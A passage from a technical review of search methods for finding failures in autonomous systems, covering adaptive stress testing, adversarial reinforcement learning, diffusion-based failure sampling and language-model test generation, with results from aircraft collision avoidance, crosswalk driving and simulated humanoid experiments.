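Lee and colleagues tested aircraft software that came as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. Their searcher controls the disturbances indirectly, by setting the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The seed fixes every random draw in the next step. The same list of seeds always reproduces the same run, so the searcher can use the list in place of the hidden state.

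The solver builds a tree in which each branch is a seed and each node is the situation that a list of seeds leads to. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Reset the simulator and start at the root.
2. Check whether the node has room for a new seed. After N visits a node may hold about kN^α seeds, where k and α are settings of the search (this α has nothing to do with the penalty). With k = 1 and α = 0.5, that is ten seeds after 100 visits. If there is room, draw a new seed at random and use it.
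3. Otherwise, use the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward that earlier runs earned from this point on after using the seed, n is the number of those runs, and c sets how much the search explores.
4. Run the simulator for one step and repeat from step 2 at the next node, until the run reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree.
5. Add that situation as a node and finish the run with random seeds.
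6. Add up the rewards and update Q for every seed along the branch. If this is the best run so far, save its seeds.

Without the cap in step 2, the search would hardly ever try a seed twice, because there are so many possible seeds, and a single run is a poor measure of a seed's value. The formula in step 3 favors seeds that have done well and seeds that have had few runs. Suppose a node has had 100 visits and c is 10. One seed has averaged −40 over 60 runs and another −45 over five. Their scores are −37.2 and −35.4, so the search tries the second seed, whose average is worse but much less certain.

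Disturbances generated from random seeds follow the probability model, so the first iterations look like ordinary random testing. Later iterations concentrate on the best branches. Lee and colleagues note that this kind of search converges to the optimal path as the number of iterations grows. With more computing time, the search therefore finds a likelier failure, but the collection doesn't become more varied. A tester can save every crash the search finds, though many will share most of their seeds with the best one.

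### What deep reinforcement learning changes

Knowing that seed 41 sends a pedestrian into the road doesn't help predict what seed 42 will do, so tree search has to try each one. Koren and colleagues replaced the tree with a neural network that chooses disturbances directly. The network takes the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car as input, and outputs the centre of a bell curve over six numbers per pedestrian, two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's sensors. The searcher draws the disturbance from this curve. After a batch of runs, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make disturbances that received more reward than expected more likely, and limits the size of each adjustment to keep training stable.

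Because similar positions produce similar outputs, the network can apply what it learns in one run to others. It needed fewer simulator steps than tree search, but it also needed access to the simulator's state. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) removed this requirement by using a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of its previous disturbances.

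They also gave the network the starting situation as an input, so that one network could search from any start in a continuous range. In their crosswalk problem, five numbers describe a start, including the car's distance and speed. Trying five values of each would take 3,125 separate searches. A single network also covers the starts between those values, which adds variety to a training set. But from any given start, it learns to produce only the highest-scoring failure.

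### What "most likely" leaves out

Suppose each region in the two-region example is a single track with one way of crashing. The joint probability of driving on the A track and crashing is 0.0005, and for the B track it is 0.001. A search for the most likely failure returns the crash on B and never the one on A, which is the opposite of what the fastest searcher finds.

This result also depends on how finely the space is divided. If B consists of 100 equally common tracks, each has a joint probability of 0.00001, a fiftieth of A's. The same search now returns A, although B still causes two thirds of the crashes. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer argue that the most likely failure is useful partly because no other failure is more likely. That limits the probability of each failure but not their total probability, which a classifier's false negative rate depends on.

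Which collision counts as most likely also depends on the probability model. The crosswalk experiment uses a simplified model in which pedestrians, on average, hold their course whatever the car does. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that a real pedestrian's movements could depend on the car's position and on the pedestrian's attention.

Their reward doesn't use the exact log-likelihood either. It charges log(1 + M) for each disturbance, where M is its distance from the average in standard deviations. (With several variables, M is the Mahalanobis distance.) Under a bell curve, the log-likelihood falls by M²/2. Compare a single jolt of four standard deviations with four small pushes of one standard deviation each:

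| Cost per disturbance | One large jolt | Four small pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, M²/2 | 8 | 2 |
| M | 4 | 4 |
| log(1 + M) | 1.6 | 2.8 |

The pushes are about 400 times more likely than the jolt, but a penalty of log(1 + M) ranks the jolt as the more likely failure. Koren and Kochenderfer use M itself as the penalty, which treats the two as equally likely. The choice of penalty could therefore determine whether a classifier is trained mostly on sudden shocks or mostly on slow drift.

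### Adversarial environment agents

Adversarial environment agents usually have no probability model. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) aimed to train simulated robots to keep walking when friction or their mass changed. They treated these changes as extra forces on the body and trained a second agent to choose the forces.

At every step, both agents observe the state. The robot, called the protagonist, moves its joints, and the adversary pushes on chosen points, such as the feet of a two-legged walker. Whenever the protagonist earns a reward of r, the adversary earns −r. The game is therefore zero-sum, and its solution is an equilibrium in which neither agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

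Solving such a game exactly takes too much computation, so Pinto and colleagues alternate between training the protagonist against a fixed adversary and training the adversary against a fixed protagonist. If the adversary never changed, the protagonist could learn to handle only that adversary's pushes. The procedure may not reach the equilibrium, which *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) describes as typically difficult to find.

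The adversary needs a limit on its force, because otherwise it can knock the robot over every time and the robot's protagonist policy learns nothing. Pinto and colleagues use the limit to set how pessimistic the training is. A limit of zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and a higher limit concentrates training on worse outcomes. An unlimited adversary would be just as useless for training a classifier, because if every starting position ends in a fall, every label is positive and the classifier can't learn which positions are dangerous.

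*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that in a zero-sum game, even an adversary limited in how much it can disturb the system almost always does best by applying the maximum disturbance. The paper therefore rewards the adversary partly for using weak disturbances. This reward works much like the log-likelihood term in adaptive stress testing, except that the designer chooses its weight instead of estimating how often each disturbance occurs.

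A zero-sum adversary is also rewarded for any loss of performance, catastrophic or not. It could get as much reward for slowing the walker slightly throughout an episode as for making it fall once. Someone collecting catastrophes would have to reward the adversary only for catastrophes, as Christiano's game does.

In the two-region example, an adversary that picks tracks would pick A. If the car then learns to handle A, the adversary's best choice becomes B, so training the two together can produce some variety. But if the car is a finished product, the adversary can keep picking A. Training the car also makes the labels of earlier crashes outdated.

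### Excluding failures that nobody could avoid

A force limit is a crude way to keep the game fair, and some environments have no obvious equivalent. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained an agent to find its way to a goal among obstacles whose positions were not fixed in advance. Random placement rarely produces walls, let alone a maze. An adversary that minimises the agent's reward can make the task impossible by walling off the goal.

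Their method, PAIRED, adds a second navigator called the antagonist, which works with the adversary. Both navigators attempt the same maze. The adversary's reward is the regret, defined as

regret = antagonist's reward − protagonist's reward

If the maze is impossible, both navigators get nothing, so the regret is zero. The adversary earns a reward only for mazes that the antagonist handles better than the protagonist. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to find harder mazes that are still solvable.

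Dennis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret succeeds wherever success is possible. Every outcome must be either a success or a failure, with a gap of G between the rewards for the worst success and the best failure. Rewards must vary by less than G among successes and by less than G among failures, and some policy must succeed wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is always below G, while any policy that fails where it could have succeeded has a regret of at least G there, so minimising the worst-case regret rules out such failures.

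The theorem measures regret against the best possible policy, while PAIRED measures it against another agent in training. If both agents fail for the same reason, the measured regret is zero and the search isn't rewarded for finding the failure. The search could therefore miss the failures that current training methods don't fix.

Luck can also distort the regret estimate. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues run both agents several times and subtract the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best. Suppose the agents are driving, and a finish scores 1 and a crash scores 0. On track A, both agents crash on half of their runs. With four runs each, the antagonist's best score averages 0.94, so the estimated regret averages 0.44 even though the agents are equally good. On track B, the antagonist never crashes and the protagonist crashes on a tenth of its runs, so the estimate averages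 only 0.1. The adversary would choose track A, although track B is where the protagonist has something to learn.

Lee and colleagues use a similar comparison in differential adaptive stress testing, a variant that runs two simulators in parallel and looks for the most likely path on which a new system fails and an existing one does not. This helps check whether an update has introduced new faults, but it leaves out any fault the two systems share.

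Written rules can replace the second agent. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing tended to return unavoidable collisions, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car. They added the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety driving rules, which define safe distances and how a car must respond when it is too close. A collision counts as a failure only if the car broke the rules in more than a chosen fraction of time steps. They warn that the rules' settings affect which failures the search finds. Like any labelling by fault, the filter also leaves out unavoidable collisions that an alarm might need.

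### Paying for variety

Even when unavoidable failures are excluded, a search can keep finding the same avoidable one, which Corso and colleagues describe as a second problem with adaptive stress testing. They address it by adding a bonus for crashes that differ from earlier ones. To compare two crashes, they divide each path into the same number of segments and average the distances between the centres of matching segments. The bonus for a new crash is its average distance from the best crashes found so far, multiplied by an adjustable weight γ.

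The setting γ controls how much likelihood the search gives up for distance from earlier crashes. If the other rewards are exact log-likelihoods and γ is 1 per metre, a crash whose path is five metres further from the earlier ones can be about 150 times less likely (e^5) and still score the same. With a small γ the search keeps finding similar crashes, while a large γ makes it collect bizarre ones.

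The bigger difficulty is that a crash's cause can't be inferred from its path alone. A car that fails to detect pedestrians will hit one at the near kerb and another at the far kerb, and the bonus treats these as different crashes. It also treats a sensor fault and a braking fault as identical if they produce the same path. A bonus based on causes would need some way to recognise them, which is close to what the classifier is supposed to learn.

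### Sampling instead of maximising

Another solution is to sample from the failure distribution, which is the deployment distribution restricted to failures. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) aim to do this in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. They argue that optimisers tend to converge to a single failure, such as the most extreme or the most likely.

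In the two-region example, this produces A and B crashes in a ratio of one to two, as in real use. How finely the regions are divided doesn't change the ratio, because the 100 small B tracks together still receive two thirds of the draws.

The method trains a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into data through many small corrections, to generate complete sequences of disturbances. The network also takes a requested safety margin as input, where a margin of zero means failure.

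1. Train the network on ordinary runs.
2. Generate sequences for margins spread evenly between the current threshold and failure.
3. Run them in the simulator and measure the true margins.
4. Lower the threshold to the level that a fixed share of the new runs reached, between 30% and 50% in their experiments.
5. Add the runs to the data, retrain on those below the threshold, and repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches failure.

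The experiments used 50,000 or 100,000 simulations per problem, so the method is practical only with a simulator that needs fairly little compute. The method also needs a graded margin to failure. Sampling is somewhat less efficient than adaptive stress testing at producing failures. On a simulated lunar lander, about two thirds of the sampled runs failed, compared with 91% for adaptive stress testing.

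The algorithm is also not guaranteed to meet its goal of producing samples that match the real failures. Unlike the cross-entropy method, the published version retrains on generated cases without weighting them. If early rounds produce too many A crashes, later rounds may not restore the one-to-two ratio, so the match has to be checked by measurement.

The same approach has since spread to traffic simulations. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that a generator cannot cover a wide range of failures if it concentrates on one or a few of the most likely modes. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) compresses diffusion models into faster ones that run while the car is driving. The car's planner uses the sampled failures to choose its next action, so the samples serve as warnings without a separate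 classifier.

Even perfect sampling finds failures in proportion to their probability, regardless of how much harm they would cause. A tester could multiply each failure's probability by its estimated harm, but would then need to know the harm of failures the search has not yet found.

### Language models that propose the tests

All these searchers need someone to define the disturbances in advance, as accelerations, forces or obstacle positions. A language model can write test situations in ordinary language. *Using Large Language Models for Black-Box Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to propose goals, plans and then concrete scenarios for a packaged simulation model. Only four of its seven scenarios were valid, and people had to correct or discard some of the output at each stage. A set of six generated scenarios then detected 47 of about 70 planted faults, and an expert's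 scenarios detected 48. This suggests that a language model can save an expert some work, but not that it finds failures the expert would miss.

Other recent systems use earlier results to choose what to try next. *AdaT²* (2026) tests whether conversational agents follow their policies. A language model writes each test from a statement about the agent and an instruction for varying the test, and a judge's verdict influences which statement and instruction are paired next. Every attempt requires at least one model call, so the method has to spread a small number of attempts over many parts of the policy.

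*ProbeLLM* (2026) also distinguishes single wrong answers from failure modes. It scores the search by what the whole set of failures shows about failure modes, so a hundred copies of one mistake need not count a hundred times. This is closer to what is needed for a training set, if the grouping reflects real causes.

Plausibility is easier to check in text than in a space of random forces, because a person can read the tests. For *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), a BMW expert reviewed failures of a voice-style car control assistant that ran on GPT-5. The failures included ignored requests, unrequested actions, and confirmations of changes that had not happened. The expert judged all five proposed failure types realistic, but that judgment doesn't measure how often drivers would encounter each.

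Estimating how often a failure would occur in real use is harder. *CART* (2026), which describes an adaptive attack system for language models, warns that the share of tests the system gives a category is not an estimate of how common that category is in the real world. In its experiments, the category with the highest failure rate received relatively few tests. Adaptive stress testing gets its likelihoods from a model of the disturbances, and free text has no obvious equivalent of that model. A language model assigns a probability to each sentence, but this measures how likely the model is to write the sentence, not how likely a user is to send it. Developers could compare the failure modes they find with logs of real conversations, though the logs would be little help with modes too rare to appear in them.

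## Search experiments in aviation, driving and locomotion simulators

In a simulator, a program can check whether a collision happened, and anyone can replay the run that led to it. Some simulators also need so little compute that millions of random runs can establish the true failure rate, which can then be compared with the search's results. Most of the experiments that established these methods date from 2018 to 2023. The driving experiments tested controllers far simpler than those in current self-driving cars, so their speed-ups are mainly of historical interest, but the kinds of failure they found are still informative.

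### Aircraft that nearly collide

Airliners carry a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend when there is a risk of collision. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of one such system, ACAS X, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older one, TCAS. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

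Each search of a two-aircraft encounter started with positions and speeds drawn from a statistical model of radar records. The simulated sensors had no noise. The pilots followed every instruction exactly, five seconds after the first one and three seconds after any later one. The searcher controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction. When they had one, it still controlled their turns, because ACAS X instructions concern only climbing and descending.

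Tree search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 iterations on each. It also found near collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, which began with the aircraft on a circle, all heading for its centre. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling with the same computing time found no near collisions.

The 18% is not a collision rate, because the starting positions came from a distribution that favours dangerous encounters and the searcher then looked for the worst way for the pilots to fly. Lee and colleagues say they can't tell whether near collisions were impossible in the other 82 encounters or the search missed them.

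The researchers sorted the failures by hand and found that few of the near collisions had a single cause. In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the pilot who had been told to climb started from below the other aircraft. In others, one aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended fast. Some pilots manoeuvred hard in the wrong direction before obeying, and some suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely.

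Lee and colleagues consider most of these cases very rare in practice. The sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because the real system warns pilots about nearby traffic well before it gives an instruction, and the simulator omits this warning. The search correctly finds the most likely failure under the model, but the model overestimates how often pilots fly carelessly, so better optimisation wouldn't help.

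One of the three-aircraft failures is better evidence that a search can find real faults. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so an aircraft between two others can receive conflicting messages. The middle aircraft normally stays level while the others go around it. The search found encounters in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages, flew at the same vertical rate and converged. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

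### Failures of one system but not the other

ACAS X was safer than TCAS overall, but the developers also wanted to know where it was worse. Differential stress testing looks for such cases by running both systems in parallel on the same random seeds. The searcher's score rises if ACAS X fails, falls if TCAS fails, and rises with the likelihood of both paths.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters and kept the ten best paths from each, 27,000 in all. They then swapped the two systems and repeated the search.

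| System that fails | Near collisions found | Starting encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, while TCAS copes | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS, while ACAS X copes | 39 | 22 |

TCAS has 39% more failures than ACAS X by the first count and 120% more by the second. The difference is larger by the second count because more of the ACAS X failures are repeats from the same starting encounter. Neither figure measures risk, and Lee and colleagues note only that the result agrees in direction with random-sampling studies. On three large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%.

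The individual failures are more useful than the counts because they give developers details they can act on, while a failure rate only shows that something is wrong. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids unnecessary alarms but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one case, both aircraft were closing vertically at more than 70 feet per second, and the pilots couldn't level off in time. Several TCAS failures involved reversed instructions. TCAS issued instructions to climb or descend, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilots responded, and the response then brought them closer together. In two encounters, the aircraft crossed three times before the near collision.

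One weakness of this comparison is that the two simulators draw the same disturbances only until the systems behave differently. After that, the same seed can make the pilots fly differently in each simulator, so one system may avoid the failure partly because its pilots happened to fly more helpfully. Replaying the disturbances from the failed run on the other system would help separate this effect from a difference between the systems themselves.

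The failures also differ widely in likelihood. Lee and colleagues use each path's probability density under the encounter model as a rough measure of how likely it is. Among their examples of ACAS X failures, the densities range from 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹. The search looks separately for the most likely failure from each starting encounter, so it returns one even when every failure is extremely unlikely. In another example, they say it's unclear whether the aircraft could have reached their starting positions. A training set with one copy of each path would weight all these failures equally.

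Moss and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to search for failures in flight-path prediction software by varying the waypoints and winds. The main failure it found was an inconsistency in the length of a predicted arc. The developers usually tested the software on a database of existing routes. Adaptive stress testing found more failures, and more likely ones, than random sampling or the cross-entropy method. Engineers could fix these software faults before deployment, and such faults don't depend on unusual flying.

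### A pedestrian at a crosswalk

The driving studies share a small test problem. A car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian tries to cross. The car's controller is a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following the vehicle ahead. The controller treats a pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to stop behind and ignores anyone who hasn't yet stepped off the kerb. Koren and colleagues say that this controller isn't safe, and that they wanted to show that a search could exploit it.

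The paper counts any collision as a failure and compares tree search with deep reinforcement learning in three scenarios. The table below shows the number of simulator steps each method used. For tree search, it gives both the average for one run and that average multiplied by 100, which the paper uses to represent the number of runs needed for confidence in the result.

| Scenario | One tree search | 100 tree searches | Deep reinforcement learning |
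|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the lane | 4.9 million | 491 million | 0.8 million |
| Pedestrian further back | 18,500 | 1.85 million | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | 1.61 billion | 1 million |

The paper's figures show that the neural network needed 43% of the steps that tree search did in the second scenario, although the paper states that it always needed less than 1%. Finding just one crash from that starting position takes about 40 times less computation with a single tree search than with training the network. The network keeps its advantage in the other two scenarios, but the correction reduces it to factors of about 6 and 16. The network found more likely collisions in all three scenarios, partly because tree search kept adding small amounts of sensor noise that did nothing to cause the crash.

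In the first scenario, the pedestrian walks into the road and turns towards the car. In the third, one of the two pedestrians does much the same. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for both crashes, and say that the designer learns nothing from them about how to improve the car. In the second scenario, the pedestrian keeps walking and the car detects them too late because it doesn't monitor the area beyond the kerb. That is a real fault with an obvious remedy, which makes this crash the most useful of the three. It was also the easiest to find, since the pedestrian hardly had to do anything unusual.

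All three scenarios start from a fixed position. Koren and Kochenderfer varied the start, which is described by five numbers. They divided the range of each number in two, giving 32 regions, and searched from the centre of each region. Tree search found a collision from 21 of the centres, and a recurrent network trained separately for each centre found one from 30.

Their single network for the whole range found collisions in all 32 regions when it could try many starts in each region and keep the best. Starting only from the 32 centres, as the other methods did, it found 25 collisions and missed at least five centres from which a collision was possible. However, its collisions were more likely on average, and the most likely one didn't start at any of the centres, so a search limited to those points would have missed it.

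For collecting training examples, it seems sensible to explore the range with the single network and then run separate searches from the starts where it finds no crash, because a start that seems safe is a bad negative example if the search missed a crash.

### Repeated crashes and blameless cars

Corso and colleagues showed how repetitive a search can be with a more crowded version of the crosswalk, which had two cars, one behind the other, and a pedestrian on each side of the road. A failure occurred when the leading car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. They used tree search to look for 25 failures, first with the ordinary adaptive stress testing reward and then with the bonus for paths that differ from earlier ones. Both searches ran for the same number of iterations.

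| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | With the variety bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches a stopped car | 25 | 15 |
| Leading car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The ordinary search returned the same failure 25 times, with a pedestrian walking into a stationary car that was not at fault. This would make a very poor training set, because a classifier with only these positive examples could learn that stopping near pedestrians is dangerous. It would also have no examples of the two failures in which a car is at fault.

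With the variety bonus, the second search found both failure modes that the first had missed, without any extra iterations. Still, 15 of its 25 failures are pedestrians approaching a stopped car, presumably by different routes. The new proportions are not an estimate of what happens on roads, since they depend on how strongly the designer rewards variety. The table also covers only one small traffic scene and doesn't show how many failure modes the second search missed.

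A second experiment examined whether the car was to blame for collisions. With one car and one pedestrian, the team trained a searcher, drew 1,000 sequences of disturbances from it, and kept those that ended in a collision. Under the ordinary reward, the car had usually followed the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules throughout. In a typical example, the car slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. When the reward required the car to have broken the rules, it did so in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, the car didn't stop for a pedestrian directly in front of it because its sensor readings were noisy.

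Every crash involved improper driving largely because of the new definition of failure. The more useful result is that such crashes existed and the searcher could find them. Corso and colleagues tested the blame rule and the variety bonus separately, and left combining them for later work. Combining them matters for a training set because the blame rule doesn't prevent a searcher from repeatedly finding the same crash.

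Human labels, like written rules, can direct a search. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) asked people to label moments of simulated driving as dangerous or safe, then trained a classifier on the labels and used its output as part of the searcher's reward. They tested a learned driving controller on a three-lane highway with 40 other vehicles. The searcher chose when the eight nearest vehicles changed lane, braked or accelerated. The usual likelihood term was hard to define because these choices have no natural average to measure a disturbance against, and because drivers react to one another.

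The classifier also estimated its uncertainty. When this uncertainty was high, the reward gave more weight to the distance to the vehicle ahead. In one of two starting situations, the median share of moments that broke the safety rules was 32% with this search, compared with 21% with a search that used distance alone. A third search, guided by the driving controller's estimates of which decisions were important, did only slightly better than the distance-only search.

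These failures are more dangerous by human standards but less likely to occur. Using them to train the next classifier would also be circular, because the search favours moments that the current classifier already labels dangerous. The search earns almost no reward for a danger that the classifier confidently labels safe, so finding those false negatives would require a different objective.

### Learning from weaker agents

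All the searches described so far had some measure of how close a run came to failure. Uesato and colleagues could see only whether a run failed, so they trained their failure probability predictor on records of weaker versions of the agent.

The method works as follows:

1. During training, save the starting situation of every episode and whether the agent failed. Also save how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions in order to explore.
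2. Discard the earliest records, in which the agent fails at almost everything. The team kept the last 150,000 episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.
3. Train the failure probability predictor on the rest. Its inputs are the situation, the stage of training and the amount of noise.
4. Set those last two inputs to match the finished agent, and use the predictor to choose which situations to test.

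The paper uses a simplified case to explain why this can work. Suppose the chance of failure is g(x) × h(θ), where g(x) is how difficult situation x is and h(θ) is how error-prone agent θ is. If an earlier agent fails 100 times as often as the finished one, each of its runs supplies, on average, 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. The predictor may still be badly wrong about h for the finished agent, but this has little effect because it multiplies every prediction by the same number. That doesn't change which situation ranks highest, and the number cancels out in the importance sampling estimate.

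For each test run, the searcher scored 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random standing poses and ran the agent on the one with the highest prediction. The team repeated this for five agents in each simulator. The table gives the expected number of episodes until the first failure, with the range across agents in brackets.

| | Random testing | Replaying old failures | Predictor-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
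| Driving: hits a wall | 1,000 (200–2,700) | no usable cases | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid: falls | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) |

The median computing time needed to find a failure dropped from 2.7 hours to 1.1 minutes for driving crashes and from 77 hours to 6 minutes for humanoid falls. Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. With training included, finding a single failure was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. The predictor only has to be trained once, so for someone who wants thousands of failures, the relevant ratios are the larger ones measured in episodes.

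The team also varied how many candidates the searcher scored before each run. With ten times as many candidates, the searcher needed even fewer episodes, by a median factor of 1.7 for driving and 2.4 for the humanoid. The paper doesn't sort the failures by cause, so we don't know whether the extra selection made them less varied, as it did in the two-region example.

### Do weak and strong agents fail alike?

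The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier versions. For example, early versions of a driving agent might crash at hairpins because they turn too late, while the finished agent turns in time but drives fast enough to lose control at blind crests. The old records would contain many hairpin crashes and few or no crest crashes, so the predictor would direct the search to tracks that are now safe. The predictor also takes the stage of training as an input, which could help if crest crashes had begun to appear before training ended, but not if they appear only in the finished agent.

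The replay column gives some evidence about this assumption. Replaying the humanoid's old failures was usually better than random testing, but took about 300 times as many episodes as using the predictor. One of the five humanoids no longer fell from any of the poses that had made it fall during training. An agent can therefore learn to handle its old failures without becoming safe, and an archive of them goes out of date. The general pattern of which situations are difficult does carry over.

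In the driving experiment, the predictor found a crash on the test tracks in about five runs, even though it had learned only from crashes on tracks that the test would never produce. Uesato and colleagues had trained the car on deliberately harder tracks with sharper turns, so fewer than 20 of its training tracks could have come from the test distribution, and the car hadn't crashed on any of those.

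Even so, finding a failure quickly shows only that some of the finished agent's failures resemble earlier ones, since such a search finds the similar failures first. If a tenth of the humanoid's falls had an entirely new cause, the search would still do very well as measured by the number of episodes to the first fall.

The team also compared 50 versions of the humanoid and found that versions from later in training could be less reliable than earlier ones. Using predictor-guided estimates, the team chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

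### What an accurate failure rate shows about coverage

To estimate failure rates, Uesato and colleagues used the predictor for importance sampling instead of picking the most dangerous candidate. They counted the runs needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. In driving, importance sampling took 750 runs, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it took 15,000, compared with 510,000.

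They take these numbers as evidence of good coverage, but low variance alone can't establish that, as the two-region example showed. The real support comes from the true rates, which they measured separately with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones.

The reference rate for the humanoid has a margin of error of up to 20%, so even an estimate that matched it exactly could leave out a cause responsible for one fall in ten.

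The random runs could have shown more directly whether the guided search found every kind of failure. At the median failure rates, they would contain about 5,000 crashes and 180 falls in their natural proportions, which researchers could sort by cause and compare with the failures the search found. The paper compares only the failure rates. The experiment would be worth repeating because the same random failures could also measure the false negative rate of a classifier trained on the failures from the guided search.

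The coverage claim also applies only to the estimator, not to the faster search that finds a crash in five runs and a fall in 33. The estimator's samples are the safer choice for a training set, even though they contain fewer failures per run.

Two design choices probably help the estimator's coverage. The predictor is trained on weaker agents, so it tends to overestimate risk, which is safer than underestimating it. The humanoid's predictor also compares each pose with its 32 nearest neighbours in the training records and gives a higher risk when none of them is close. Unfamiliar situations are therefore tested more often than if the predictor treated a lack of evidence as a sign of safety.

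These experiments would be hard to reproduce with a real machine. At the speed implied by the paper's timings, even simulating 20 million humanoid episodes would take more than a year and a half on the equipment used for the search comparison. A car maker that could afford an equivalent amount of test driving would not need the faster estimate.

### A real car among simulated traffic

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) ran part of the search outside a simulator. They trained the vehicles around the car under test to make dangerous manoeuvres at chosen moments, and used data on ordinary driving to estimate how likely those manoeuvres were. They then applied importance weights to the resulting crashes to estimate the crash rate.

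Feng and colleagues faced a learning problem similar to the humanoid's, since almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the searcher nothing to learn from. Uesato and colleagues obtained more failures by using weaker agents. Feng and colleagues instead removed the moments that didn't affect safety from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is what "dense" refers to. They report that the trained traffic made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

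They also ran a physical automated car on a highway test track and an urban one. Augmented reality placed simulated vehicles around it, so the car could respond to a dangerous lane change without putting a second physical car at risk. This tests the real vehicle's steering, braking and software on a real road surface. But a model still determines how the other drivers behave, so the estimated crash rate is only as accurate as the model's estimate of how often people drive dangerously.

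### From a simple simulator to a detailed one

Most searches need thousands of runs, which take a lot of computation in a simulator that models cameras, tyres and the car's full software. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first searched for a crash in a crude simulator and then tried to reproduce it in a detailed one. They started the detailed simulator just before the crash and trained a searcher to cause a crash from that point. Each time it succeeded, they moved the starting point earlier, until the searcher could cause a crash from the beginning of the run.

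| What the crude simulator left out | Steps when searching the detailed simulator directly | Steps when starting from the crude crash |
|---|---|---|
| Four of every five time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 |
| Precise positions and speeds | 46,800 | 13,320 |
| Software that smooths sensor readings | 44,800 | 18,600 |
| Simulated lidar | 135,000 | 6,330 |

The counts exclude the steps run in the crude simulator, which numbered between 25,600 and 112,000. Reusing the network from the crude simulator reduced the counts further in the first three cases, to 2,750 steps in the third. But the paper also mentions attempts in which the reused network found no failure and a new one did.

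The method can also reject spurious failures, meaning crashes that happen only because the crude simulator is inaccurate. If the searcher can't reproduce a crash after several moves backward, it abandons the case. This is useful when collecting training examples, because a spurious crash would otherwise become a false positive label. But a rejected crash isn't necessarily spurious, because the searcher might have failed to find a nearby crash that does exist.

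In the final test, the team found a crash in DriveSim, a detailed commercial simulator from NVIDIA, after 4,060 steps and about ten hours. This shows that the search is practical in such a simulator. It doesn't show what the search would find in a commercial self-driving system, because the car was still running the simple controller from the crosswalk studies.

Koren and colleagues note that some failures in the detailed simulator may have no counterpart in the crude one. Starting from crashes found in the crude simulator could make those failures harder to find. The researchers consider this acceptable for finding one likely, instructive failure, but possibly a critical flaw for estimating the total failure rate. It is also a problem for a training set, which needs to include failures that the crude simulator can't produce.

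The same problem arises when moving from the most detailed simulator to the road. A simulated crash can prove that the software makes a bad decision on certain inputs, and engineers can replay it to find out why, but it can't prove that a real sensor would produce those inputs or that a real pedestrian would walk that way. In the aviation study, the missing traffic warnings made some failures look too likely. Errors that make failures look too unlikely are harder to notice. If a simulator has no glare, the search can't find a crash caused by glare, and the 20 million random runs used to check the search will miss it too.

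## Danger classifiers trained on searched or imagined states

Most of the simulator studies stopped once the search had found failures, without training a classifier on them or checking whether an agent that relies on the classifier stays out of danger. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) did both with a method named ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). It searches inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what follows from an action, so a person can label dangerous states without the agent having to enter them.

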